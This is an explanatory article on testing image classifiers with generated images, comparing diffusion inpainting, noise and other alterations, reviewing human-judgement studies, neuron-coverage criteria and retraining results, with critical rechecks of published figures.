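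Riccio and Tonella tested two such validators, which set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images and, in this experiment, rejected images with errors above its 99.99th percentile. DAIV also needs a set of unrelated images, such as celebrity faces for ImageNet, and uses the threshold that best separates them from the training data.

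The two validators agreed with people on about 78% of images overall, but on ImageNet they accepted every generated image, including some that people saw as meaningless patchworks. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost any combination of colours and textures. Because the validators rejected nothing, their 87% agreement with people on ImageNet is just the share of images that people accepted.

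On MNIST, the validators had the opposite problem. One generator, DeepXplore, can alter the lighting of an image or add small patches. People agreed that 75 of its digits were recognisable and 18 were not. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 recognisable digits and accepted all 18 unrecognisable ones. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so the VAE classes a slightly grey background as abnormal, even though it does not bother a person.

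Reconstruction error also cannot be used to detect a wrong label. If a 5 has become a perfect 3, the image resembles the training data as closely as before, so the error does not rise even though the label is still 5.

### Human judgements of reported failures

The same study by Riccio and Tonella measured how often generators preserve labels. They ran five generators, none of them a diffusion model, until each had produced 100 images that a classifier got wrong on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Four of them also produced 20 images each for ImageNet. All the seed images showed the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. The researchers recruited 220 people online and had two of them judge each image, either by naming a class or by saying that the image did not belong to the domain.

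The results for SVHN show why the two questions need separate answers.

| Generator | What it changes | Recognisable as a house number | Original label kept, among recognisable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting and patches | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Faint pixel noise | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | The code of a generative model | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Internal features of a GAN | 81% | 46% |
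| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 61% | 9% |

When Sinvad started from a 5, it usually produced a good house number, but rarely another 5. The classifier's changed answer was therefore often correct. On average, only 38% of the recognisable SVHN images kept their label.

DLFuzz's 50% is harder to interpret because the generator adds only slight noise. Some of the original photographs may already have been hard to read, since SVHN images are tiny and often include neighbouring digits. Showing people the originals as well would separate this difficulty from damage done by the generator. The percentages also exclude images on which the two judges disagreed, about a quarter of those from SVHN. These images are probably less clear than the rest, so the true share of recognisable images may be lower.

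Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated this kind of study with VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their program starts from an image that the classifier gets right, then repeatedly changes the generator's latent vector to reduce:

fitness = (confidence in the expected class) − (highest confidence in any other class)

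It stops when this value becomes negative, meaning the classifier has changed its answer. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for each task and started every generator from 100 latent vectors. Then 364 people judged the resulting failures, again two per image.

The table gives results for the larger of two sizes of change. A confirmed failure is one where both judges found that the image was recognisable and still fitted its original label.

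| Task | Failures with diffusion | Recognisable | Label also kept | Confirmed, diffusion | Confirmed, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% | 44% |
| SVHN | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% | 7% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% | 27% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% | 44% |

The diffusion model did better than the GAN on photographs of objects and worse on digits. But even on CIFAR-10, people confirmed fewer than half of its failures. The unconfirmed failures include images on which the judges disagreed, so they are not all false alarms. Riccio and Tonella excluded such images from their percentages, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

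These rates probably understate how reliable careful inpainting can be. Maryam and colleagues' program generates the whole picture and keeps changing it until the classifier gives another answer, which can happen because the teddy bear has turned into something else. An inpainting program that repaints only the background cannot alter the object's pixels, though it can still add a second object. Repainting the object itself carries a risk closer to the one in the table.

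People should also check that the edit took place. When Wang and colleagues asked for a 180-degree rotation, all four editors failed, with average alignment ratings between 0.0 and 0.1. The three editors that used a separate language model still received validity ratings of 4.2 to 4.5, since they mostly returned the original picture. An unchanged picture always keeps its label, but classifying it correctly doesn't show that a classifier can handle rotated images.

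### A narrower check for driving scenes

An automatic check can be more reliable when only one part of the image determines the right answer. For a network that keeps a car in its lane, that part is the road, so the scenery may change freely as long as the road keeps its shape. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used this to test such networks, comparing three ways to give scenes from a driving simulator new weather, seasons or locations.

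- Instruction editing: InstructPix2Pix redraws the whole image from a request such as "change season to autumn".
- Inpainting: Stable Diffusion repaints everything except the road, using an exact road mask from the simulator.
- Inpainting with refinement: a second diffusion model partly redraws the inpainted image to blend the old and new parts, guided by the edges in the original scene.

To check the results, a segmentation network marks the road in the original and edited images, and the program scores how well the two road shapes match. The researchers rejected images that scored below 0.9. Between 52% and 99% of images passed, depending on the method, and inpainting did best.

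People then looked at 108 pairs of images, half of which the program had accepted, and decided whether both showed the same road. At least two thirds of the people agreed on 87 pairs.

| | Same road, according to people | Different road, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the program | 48 | 3 |
| Rejected by the program | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report an error rate of 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. A more useful figure for a tester is the share of accepted pairs that were invalid, which was 3 of 51, or 6%. Those 3 were among 23 invalid pairs, so the program missed 13% of them. It also discarded 16 of the 64 valid pairs (25%). It is still a much better filter than the VAEs in Riccio and Tonella's study, but it checks only the road and would accept a scene with a badly distorted sky.

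Diffusion models are too slow to redraw a scene as a car moves, so the researchers trained faster networks to imitate them. Across nine sets of conditions, four driving networks and three editing methods, they recorded 600 failures, 20 times as many as with the simulator's own weather and lighting. Instruction editing exposed the most failures, but people had rated its images the least realistic. In dust storms, forests and night scenes, one driving network, DAVE-2, had 74 collisions or lane departures with instruction editing and 10 with inpainting.

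The larger number could mean that instruction editing produces harder but fair tests, or that its distortions cause the failures. Baresi and colleagues consider both possible, and counting failures cannot show which is right. In sunny, summer and afternoon scenes, which resemble the training data, DAVE-2 failed only four times with instruction editing and twice with inpainting. Instruction editing therefore does not cause many failures in every scene, but it may distort the image more when the requested change is larger.

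### The control edit

Neither people nor automatic checks can rule out editing traces that only the classifier responds to, so the tester needs a control edit. For example, if the test replaces the car interior behind a dog with a beach, the control has the generator repaint the car interior behind the same dog. If the classifier fails about as often with the repainted car as with the beach, the beach is not causing the failures.

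For a fair comparison, the two edits must differ only in the requested content. They should use the same seed images, masks, generator, sampling settings and number of attempts. People should also check both sets, and the tester should compare only photographs for which both versions are valid.

Suppose all 900 valid edits in the earlier invented example have a valid control.

| | Control fails | Control correct |
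|---|---|---|
| Edit fails | 20 | 70 |
| Edit correct | 16 | 794 |

The edit fails on 10% of the photographs and the control on 4%, so the new content raises the failure rate by 6 percentage points. The formula used earlier for paired predictions on changed backgrounds gives a standard error of √(86 − 54²/900)/900, or about 1 point, and so a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 8 points. Reporting the full 10%, or comparing the edit only with the unedited photographs, would overstate the effect of the beach.

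The 6 points describe the whole set, not individual images. If the classifier fails on both versions of a photograph, the cause may be the generator's traces or a dog that is hard to recognise in any picture. The unedited photograph is worth including in the test, because a classifier that gets it wrong will probably fail on both versions.

Control edits are less exact when the tester replaces the object. Repainting a dog as a dog usually produces a different dog, perhaps in an unusual pose, so the control measures the effect of these differences as well as that of the traces. Encoding and decoding the photograph without repainting anything isolates the decoder's effect but misses any traces from the sampling steps. Running both controls gives a rough range for the effect of the traces.

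A control can also be too easy. The controls in *LANCE* and *ImageNet-E* lowered accuracy by at most a few points, but a generator may leave stronger traces when it paints an unusual scene than when it restores a familiar one. Searching for failures creates a similar imbalance. A program that tries 100 beaches and keeps the one that misleads the classifier should also try 100 repainted car interiors and keep the worst of those.

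## Do inpainted images test a classifier better than noisy ones?

Inpainting takes far more computation than adding noise, and people have to check its results more carefully. The extra work is worthwhile only if it exposes faults that noise misses. Missaoui and colleagues compared the two in 2023 and concluded that inpainting makes more effective tests, but they measured how much of a network's internal activity the images exercised, not how many predictions were wrong. A larger comparison from August 2026 does count failures, but in image search, not classification.

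### How GENFUZZER makes and selects images

GENFUZZER is a fuzzer, a program that generates many altered inputs and keeps the ones that seem useful. It works in five steps.

1. It draws a seed image from the test set, with every image equally likely.
2. It masks the main object, using a segmentation model called Mask R-CNN, and swaps the object's name in the caption for another class to make the prompt.
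3. Stable Diffusion paints the new object into the mask. The program does this for every other class, so a seed from a ten-class dataset yields nine edits.
4. A fidelity filter discards images that score too low. The tester can choose SSIM or FID, which compare the edit with the seed, or CLIP, which compares it with the prompt.
5. A coverage filter runs the classifier on the remaining images and keeps those that raise a chosen coverage criterion, a measure of how much of the network's range of internal activity the test images exercise.

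Missaoui and colleagues tried this on three datasets, each with its own convolutional network. None of the networks was a recent design, even in 2023.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, ten animal classes with 250 images each | VGG-19 | 82.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 77.20% |
| Leaves | All-ConvNet | 97.73% |

The fidelity thresholds, set by experiment, are at least 0.6 for SSIM, at least 0.8 for CLIP and at most 0.2 for FID, with the CLIP and FID scores rescaled from 0 to 1. A second fuzzer, made for comparison, adds Gaussian noise instead of inpainting.

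| | COCO | Leaves | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainted images made | 2,750 | 1,260 | 1,800 |
| Share accepted by SSIM | 49.4% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Share accepted by FID | 92.0% | 89.0% | 8.1% |
| Share accepted by CLIP | 58.0% | 97.8% | 12.6% |
| Number accepted by CLIP | 1,596 | 1,232 | 226 |
| Noisy images accepted by CLIP | 450 | 277 | 7 |

The published CLIP acceptance rate for CIFAR-10 is 20.56%, but 226 accepted images out of 1,800 is 12.6%. The filters disagree so much that an acceptance rate depends as much on the filter as on the images. FID accepted nearly twice as many COCO images as SSIM did, but less than a third as many CIFAR-10 images. Nobody checked the filters against human judgments.

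CLIP accepted only seven noisy CIFAR-10 images. The noise may have been very strong, but the paper does not give its standard deviation. Noise can also cause CLIP to make errors, and the filter would then discard images that people still recognise. Those images are the most useful for testing, because a classifier might get them wrong.

### What the coverage criteria measure

Software testers use coverage to find untested code. If no test runs a line, a bug in it would go unnoticed. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the equivalent for neural networks, with neurons in place of program statements.

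GENFUZZER supports five criteria:

- **Neuron coverage (NC)** is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test image.
- **k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC)** divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into k equal sections, ten in this case, and gives the share of sections that the test images reach.
- **Neuron boundary coverage (NBC)** counts how often the test images push neurons above or below their training ranges, with one region above and one below for each neuron.
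- **Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA)** measures how unlikely the network's activity on a test image is, given its activity on the training images.
- **IDC**, from a method called DeepImportance, concentrates on the neurons that matter most to the network's output.

A tiny network is enough to calculate neuron coverage by hand. Suppose it receives two numbers, the brightness a of the left half of a picture and the brightness b of the right half, and has four neurons:

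h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

h₃ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₄ = max(0, 1 − a − b)

The classifier returns "dog" if h₁ is above 0.78 and "panda" otherwise. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds 0.7, the threshold in GENFUZZER.

| Image | a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dog | dog |
| Noisy copy | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | panda | dog |
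| Inpainted panda | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | panda | panda |

The seed covers one of the four neurons, or 25%. The noisy copy covers the same neuron, so coverage stays at 25%. The inpainted panda covers h₂ and raises coverage to 50%. A coverage filter would therefore keep the panda, which the network classifies correctly, and discard the noisy copy, which is the only image it misclassifies.

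The result also depends on the threshold. If any output above zero counts as covering a neuron, as in the survey's definition, the noisy copy also covers h₃ and passes the filter. The threshold also affects coverage in real networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) found that a person detector's neuron coverage on ordinary test images was 64.81% with a threshold of 0.25, 56.44% with 0.5 and 2.55% with 0.75.

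### The coverage results

The next table gives Missaoui and colleagues' results, averaged over ten runs. "Initial" is the original test set.

| Dataset and images | IDC | KMNC | NBC | LSA | NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, initial | 40.29% | 2.61% | 13.66% | 22.21% | 5.93% |
| COCO, inpainting | 43.77% | 16.71% | 31.79% | 38.94% | 13.21% |
| COCO, noise | 29.01% | 14.60% | 13.26% | 18.12% | 4.86% |
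| CIFAR-10, initial | 21.06% | 13.78% | 1.61% | 1.31% | 54.90% |
| CIFAR-10, inpainting | 45.13% | 21.24% | 0.73% | 1.46% | 67.20% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 5.13% | 14.27% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.99% |
| Leaves, initial | 42.86% | 19.62% | 11.67% | 49.59% | 25.44% |
| Leaves, inpainting | 68.75% | 35.23% | 42.55% | 69.17% | 32.90% |
| Leaves, noise | 37.50% | 19.89% | 21.69% | 35.75% | 8.29% |

Inpainted images scored higher than noisy ones in all 15 comparisons and higher than the initial test set in 14. The paper claims an increase of up to 26%. This matches the rise in IDC on Leaves, but NBC on Leaves rose more, by 30.9 percentage points.

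The text describes these figures as coverage after adding the new images to the test set, but that can't be right. Adding images to a set cannot undo the coverage it already has. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, state this as a basic requirement for any coverage criterion f:

if X ⊆ Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y)

They point out that criteria with fixed thresholds or sections, such as neuron coverage, meet it automatically. Yet 11 of the 15 noise figures are lower than the initial ones, and so is one inpainting figure, for NBC on CIFAR-10.

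The most likely explanation is that the inpainting and noise rows measure the new images alone. If so, the results depend heavily on the number of images in each row, which Missaoui and colleagues do not give. If the rows contain the images that CLIP accepted, the CIFAR-10 comparison compares 226 inpainted images with seven noisy ones. Seven images can reach at most seven of a neuron's ten sections, while 226 can reach all ten. Such a small set would also explain the zeros in the noise row. On COCO, the fuzzers may have made different numbers of images. The published acceptance rate for noise is 50%, so 450 accepted images imply about 900 attempts, compared with 2,750 for inpainting.

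The large rise in KMNC on COCO, from 2.61% to 16.71%, should also be treated with caution. A single image covers one of a neuron's ten sections, or 10%, whenever the neuron's output stays within its training range. Coverage of only 2.61% across a whole test set therefore suggests that most neurons never became active or that the program counted sections in some other way.

Even with equal numbers of images, inpainting should activate more neurons because its images are more varied. One seed yields nine inpainted images, each of a different animal, whereas its noisy copies all show the same animal. This advantage has little to do with how well inpainting tests a classifier. Ordinary photographs of those nine animals might also activate more neurons, so a useful comparison would add new real photographs as a third group.

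Counting the network's misclassifications would have been a more direct test. GENFUZZER chooses each replacement from the dataset's classes, so every inpainted image has an expected label. People could have checked the misclassified images, as Maryam and colleagues later did for other generators.

### Does higher coverage mean more faults?

The coverage results would still favour inpainting if images that activate more of a network's neurons also expose more faults. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage, argues that it is a good measure of how thorough a test is. Ordinary code coverage can't distinguish a good test set from a bad one because every image passes through the same lines of code, but neuron coverage can vary widely. MNIST's standard 10,000-image test set activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers.

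Some later results also support a link. In the study by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, the detector had slightly higher neuron coverage on adversarial images than on ordinary ones (69.27% compared with 64.81% at the lowest threshold). Kim and colleagues describe a different kind of criterion, input domain coverage, that correlates strongly with fault detection. It uses a variational autoencoder to map the images themselves, without using the classifier's internal activity. It is different from the IDC in GENFUZZER, which has the same initials.

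One objection to neuron coverage is that it is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons. A criterion that reaches its maximum so quickly can't guide a longer search. The paper also reports faulty behaviour that was found after coverage had reached 100%.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives another explanation for the early successes. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout the space that the criteria divide up, while natural images occupied very little of it. Tools that searched for adversarial images while trying to raise coverage would therefore have found many faults whether or not coverage helped. On natural images, the number of errors did not correlate with coverage.

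Other researchers deliberately raised coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, added a term to existing adversarial attacks that rewards activating more neurons. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the predictions towards fewer classes. The researchers recommend judging a test generator by all three properties together. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated images with a coverage-guided fuzzer and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but the networks' quality did not, and the fuzzer was less effective than a standard adversarial attack.

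According to a summary by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, Dong and colleagues studied 100 networks using coverage criteria from the same three papers that supplied four of GENFUZZER's five. They found that a network could have high coverage without being robust, and vice versa. The criteria also correlated with one another, so agreement among GENFUZZER's five is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. However, the study measured robustness only to deliberate attacks.

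Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested whether a coverage requirement adds anything to a search for failures. They trained YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, on about 10,000 images to find people in photographs of crowds. They then searched for failures among altered copies of 5,000 other images. The alterations were either adversarial attacks or ordinary changes, such as flips, small shifts and adjustments to brightness or sharpness.

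In one version of the search, an altered image counted as a failure if the detection score fell to 60% or less of its original value (30% in a stricter setting). In the other version, the image also had to raise coverage. The researchers then retrained the detector on the failures from each search. The table gives the average relative improvement in the detector's score.

| Alterations used in retraining | Test images | With coverage requirement | Without it |
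|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Results were better with the coverage requirement in only one of the six rows, and by less than half a point. Each figure without the requirement is an average of two networks, whose results could differ by as much as ten points, so the table does not show that coverage does harm. The requirement also makes the definition of a failure stricter, which can only reduce the number of failures in a given sample. Images that raise coverage might be as useful for retraining as any others, but there would be fewer of them.

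In the same study, corrupting the test images cut the detector's score from 43.45% to 25.32%. Yet the corrupted images activated slightly fewer neurons than the clean ones at all three thresholds (63.66% compared with 64.81% at the lowest). Images that lower coverage can still cause many more errors, so the low coverage of GENFUZZER's noisy images does not mean that they would reveal few faults.

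Newer criteria are also disputed. Neural coverage, or NLC, which its developers proposed in 2023, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues show that its value can fall as a test set grows. If two images give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The developers suggested ignoring images that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the images. Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. They also object that the developers' validation assumes a more diverse test set should always have higher coverage.

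### Failures in image search

De Silva and colleagues compared their 50 techniques on image search systems, which turn each image into a list of numbers and return the images with the most similar lists. They tested two models, Amazon Titan and OpenCLIP, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, 30,000 from ImageNet and about 20,000 from March Networks, a surveillance company. For each technique, they put every image and one altered copy of it into a database, then searched the database with the originals. A result from the wrong class counted as a failure. If an altered copy no longer resembles its class, images from other classes take its place in the results.

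The reported odds ratio for each technique is the odds of a failure divided by the odds in a search of the original photographs alone. The two searches return different numbers of images, so a ratio of 1 does not mean "no effect" and only the order of the techniques is informative. PCA jitter, a slight colour change, is a useful reference point because it left both models' lists of numbers almost the same. The table averages the ratios for the two models.

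| Technique | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | March Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA jitter (almost no change) | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Erasing 5% of the image | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise on 5% of pixels | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| DA-Fusion (diffusion) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| DiffuseMix (diffusion) | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| SaSPA (diffusion) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.24 |
| Simulated weather | 0.94 | 0.21 | 1.22 |

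Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels white or black, caused far fewer failures than the three diffusion methods on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and the March Networks images the gap was small, and on ImageNet the noise caused more failures than DA-Fusion. Diffusion therefore has a clear advantage only on CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images, where generators have the most trouble preserving an object.

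Simulated weather adds effects such as fog, rain, snow and frost without a diffusion model. It caused more failures than SaSPA on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly as many on the third dataset. Some of these failures may be correct responses to images that no longer show their class. On CIFAR-10, OpenCLIP's lists for the weather images had an average similarity of only 0.288 to its lists for the originals. De Silva and colleagues therefore treat the failure figures for strong alterations as upper limits.

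They measured realism by asking LLaVA, a multimodal model, to score each image from 0 to 18. The results for noise depended heavily on the dataset:

- On ImageNet, noisy images scored 10.83, close to DA-Fusion's 10.72 and DiffuseMix's 10.50 but below the 12.00 for weather.
- On the March Networks images, noise scored only 6.50, compared with 10.89 for weather and 12.73 for erasing.
- On CIFAR-10, SaSPA had the highest score of any technique, 11.59, compared with 9.49 for noise.

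Rewording the instructions to LLaVA changed its scores by an average of 2.8 points, more than many of these gaps. The researchers also warn that such judges are unreliable on images as small as CIFAR-10's. Another advantage for SaSPA is that it uses CLIP and a classifier to discard poor images, while the noisy images were not filtered.

The researchers tested each technique at only one strength, which makes the ranking harder to interpret. Erasing 5% of an image barely affected the results, for example, but Zhong and colleagues designed Random Erasing to cover up to 40%. Diffusion came first among the ten families in an overall ranking by failures, realism and stability, with a score of 0.684, and noise came seventh with 0.641. Ordinary changes to brightness and colour scored 0.682, and the researchers did not test whether such differences were statistically significant. Their noise family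 also includes elastic distortion and shrinking the picture, but not the Gaussian noise in GENFUZZER. None of their diffusion methods uses a mask to repaint a chosen region. The study is therefore good evidence that simple alterations can compete with generated images, but it does not directly compare inpainting with noise.

### Where noise has an advantage

An ordinary computer can add noise to a photograph in a fraction of a second, whereas diffusion inpainting needs many passes through a large network.

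Noise is also easy to adjust by degree. The tester can raise its standard deviation in small steps and plot the classifier's accuracy at each step to find where it starts to fail. Diffusion models have settings such as strength and guidance, but doubling one of these does not double the change in the picture. It's also unclear how to rank scenes such as a beach, a street and a kitchen by severity.

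A noise test is easy to reproduce from the original photographs, a formula and a random seed. An inpainted test also depends on the generator, so recreating the test may be impossible if the generator was a hosted model that the company has since replaced.

Noise can match a fault in real cameras. De Silva and colleagues say salt-and-pepper noise simulates noise from sensors or the environment. ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, also includes noise. Its images and severity levels are fixed, so researchers can compare a new classifier with one from years earlier on the same test. How well a classifier handles noise from a poor sensor is weak evidence of how well it will handle a changed background, such as a dog on a beach, and vice versa.

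Another advantage of mild noise is that the original label usually stays correct, because the noise does not add a second object or replace a dog with a fox. The tester still needs people to find how much noise makes the object unrecognisable, but can then apply that limit to many images.

### A fair comparison

To compare the two methods fairly, a tester could take the same 1,000 photographs, give each a new background by inpainting, and make noisy copies at several strengths. Both changes preserve the label. Replacing the object would make the comparison less fair, because adding noise has no equivalent. People would then check the images without knowing what the classifier had predicted. A confirmed failure is an image that people recognise but the classifier gets wrong. These results are invented, and noise strengths are standard deviations on the scale from 0 to 255.

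| Images | Recognised by people | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 990 | 20 |
| Noise, standard deviation 25 | 970 | 58 |
| Noise, standard deviation 50 | 900 | 135 |
| Noise, standard deviation 100 | 600 | 240 |
| Inpainted backgrounds | 900 | 108 |

Inpainting reveals more than five times as many failures as the weakest noise. At a standard deviation of 50, where people recognise as many noisy images as inpainted ones, noise reveals more failures than inpainting. The strongest noise reveals the most, but 400 of its images are useless, and many of the others are probably hard for people too. Reporting results for the whole range of noise strengths keeps the conclusion from depending on which strength the tester chose.

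Any automatic filter should treat inpainted and noisy images alike, which is difficult with CLIP or SSIM. Having people check a random sample of the rejected images would show whether a filter favours one method.

Inpainted and noisy images can be compared using equal computing time or equal numbers of images. If inpainting takes five seconds per image and noise takes five milliseconds, an hour of computing produces 720 inpainted images or 720,000 noisy ones. But if the classifier fails on 10% of the noisy images and a person needs five seconds to check each failure, checking them would take 100 hours. Comparing equal numbers of images therefore makes more sense when people's time is more limited than computing time. When computing time is more limited, noise starts with a large advantage because it produces many more images.

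The number of photographs that fail under both methods matters as well as the number that fail under each. Suppose the classifier fails on 135 photographs with noise and 108 with inpainting. If 90 photographs fail both ways, inpainting finds only 18 that noise missed. If 15 fail both ways, it finds 93, and a tester would have good reason to use both methods. Failing both ways doesn't prove that the two failures have the same cause, because the classifier may get a hard-to-recognise dog wrong after any change. Control edits would help to identify these cases.

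The comparison should also include new photographs of the same classes and test several classifiers, including recent ones. If the new photographs reveal the same weaknesses as the inpainted images and cost about the same to obtain, the tester has little reason to risk faulty images from a generator.

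## Does retraining on generated images make a classifier more robust?

After finding images that a classifier gets wrong, a developer can add them to the training data and retrain the classifier. Accuracy on similar images nearly always rises, but the generated content may contribute little to the gain. The classifier has also had more training, and a plain black patch might have helped as much as a repainted object. The generated images can also carry information from the huge collection of real photographs used to train the generator. If the test images closely resemble the new training images, the score can rise even though the classifier is no better on other photographs.

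### Repainting parts of an object

Mallick, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *D-Feat Occlusions*, tried to use inpainting to prepare classifiers for partly hidden objects. They took 24,095 photographs in 158 classes from PartImageNet, which includes outlines of object parts. For each photograph, their program selects the largest half of the object's parts by area, rounding up the number of parts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then repaints those parts from a prompt that contains little more than the class name. They fine-tuned two networks already trained on ImageNet's classes, ConvNeXt-Base and Swin-Base, on the original and repainted photographs.

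For comparison, they tried three alterations that need no generator: painting the selected parts black, filling them with pixels from a different photograph, and applying CutMix, which ignores the part outlines.

The first test used about 8,000 ImageNet photographs with random 16-pixel squares blacked out. The second used 300 web photographs of objects behind real obstructions, three for each of 100 classes.

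| Training images | ConvNeXt, 80% black | Swin, 80% black | ConvNeXt, real obstructions | Swin, real obstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 57.27% | 71.87% | 82.03% | 76.99% |
| Blacked-out parts | 59.32% | 72.77% | 86.71% | 88.33% |
| Parts filled from another photograph | 62.87% | 72.41% | 87.89% | 86.33% |
| CutMix | 67.44% | 77.22% | 85.41% | 86.99% |
| Inpainted parts | 69.84% | 77.96% | 87.10% | 89.16% |

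With 80% of the image black, inpainting raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 12.6 points. CutMix, which needs no generator, raised it by 10.2 points, so inpainting's advantage was 2.4 points. For Swin, the advantage was only 0.7 points. With 60% of the image black, CutMix did slightly better than inpainting on Swin (85.11% vs. 84.85%).

On real obstructions, retraining with blacked-out parts raised Swin's accuracy by 11.3 points, compared with 12.2 for inpainting. For ConvNeXt, filling the parts from another photograph worked better than inpainting. Both differences are about 0.8 points, or two to three photographs out of 300. The 95% confidence interval around a score of 88% is almost 4 points either way, so the test is too small to rank these methods. Some of the published scores are impossible for one run on 300 images. For example, the paper reports 89.16% for Swin, but 267 correct answers give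 89.0% and 268 give 89.3%. The scores may be averages of several runs, though the paper does not say so.

The networks trained without altered images may be a poor baseline. The paper does not state whether they had the same fine-tuning on the 158 classes as the others. If they did not, fine-tuning accounts for part of every gain in the table. Swin's results add to this doubt. Without altered images, it scored higher than ConvNeXt at every level of black squares but 5 points lower on real obstructions. Training on each of the four kinds of altered image raised its score on real obstructions by 9 to 12 points, and a weak baseline would explain why such different images gave such similar gains.

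It is also unclear why inpainting should help with hidden parts, since the generator will usually replace a masked head with another head. The classifier then trains on more varied heads, but not on dogs whose heads are hidden. If the benefit comes from variety, extra real photographs of dogs might work just as well.

Mallick and colleagues also tested a second method, which runs Stable Diffusion on every image with an empty prompt and combines its internal features with the classifier's own. This gave ConvNeXt the study's highest score on real obstructions, 90.06%, but Swin's score of 88.08% was slightly lower than with blacked-out parts. Because this method needs the diffusion model every time it classifies an image, it is in effect a larger classifier, and its results are weak evidence about retraining an existing one.

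### Testing on images that the classifier got wrong

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) report a much larger average gain from retraining, 77.53 points, without using a diffusion model. Their fuzzer alters test photographs that the classifier gets right, for example by changing brightness or contrast or adding fog, rain or blur, and collects the altered copies that it gets wrong. They retrained each network on the failures found with one coverage criterion and tested it on failures found with other criteria.

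| Dataset | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| SVHN | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% |
| Average | 2.82% | 80.36% |

The first column is near zero because the researchers kept an altered copy only if the original network had misclassified it. That network's accuracy on these images should therefore be exactly zero, and the paper does not explain why it is slightly higher.

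Selecting images this way makes almost any other network look like an improvement. Suppose a developer trains two networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights and tests them on 1,000 altered images.

| | Second network correct | Second network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First network correct | 860 | 40 |
| First network wrong | 40 | 60 |

Both networks are 90% accurate, but on the 100 images that the first network got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second scores 40%. A developer who tested only on those 100 images would report a 40-point gain, even though the second network is no more accurate overall. The test set should therefore include every altered copy, whether or not the original network got it right.

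The held-out images in this experiment also come from the same photographs as the training images. On CIFAR-100, the fuzzer started from 7,400 photographs and the searches produced 923,289 failures, an average of about 125 per photograph. With the seed-selection method the researchers recommend, a search used up to 99.4% of the available photographs. Nearly every held-out image therefore probably shared its source photograph with at least one training image. For example, a held-out image might be a foggy copy of a photograph that appeared in the training set with blur.

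This may help to explain why, after retraining, the CIFAR-100 network was 85.44% accurate on the altered images but only about 77% accurate on the unaltered test set. The altered images come from photographs that the original network already classified correctly, so they are probably easier than average. The network may also have learned to recognise the individual photographs.

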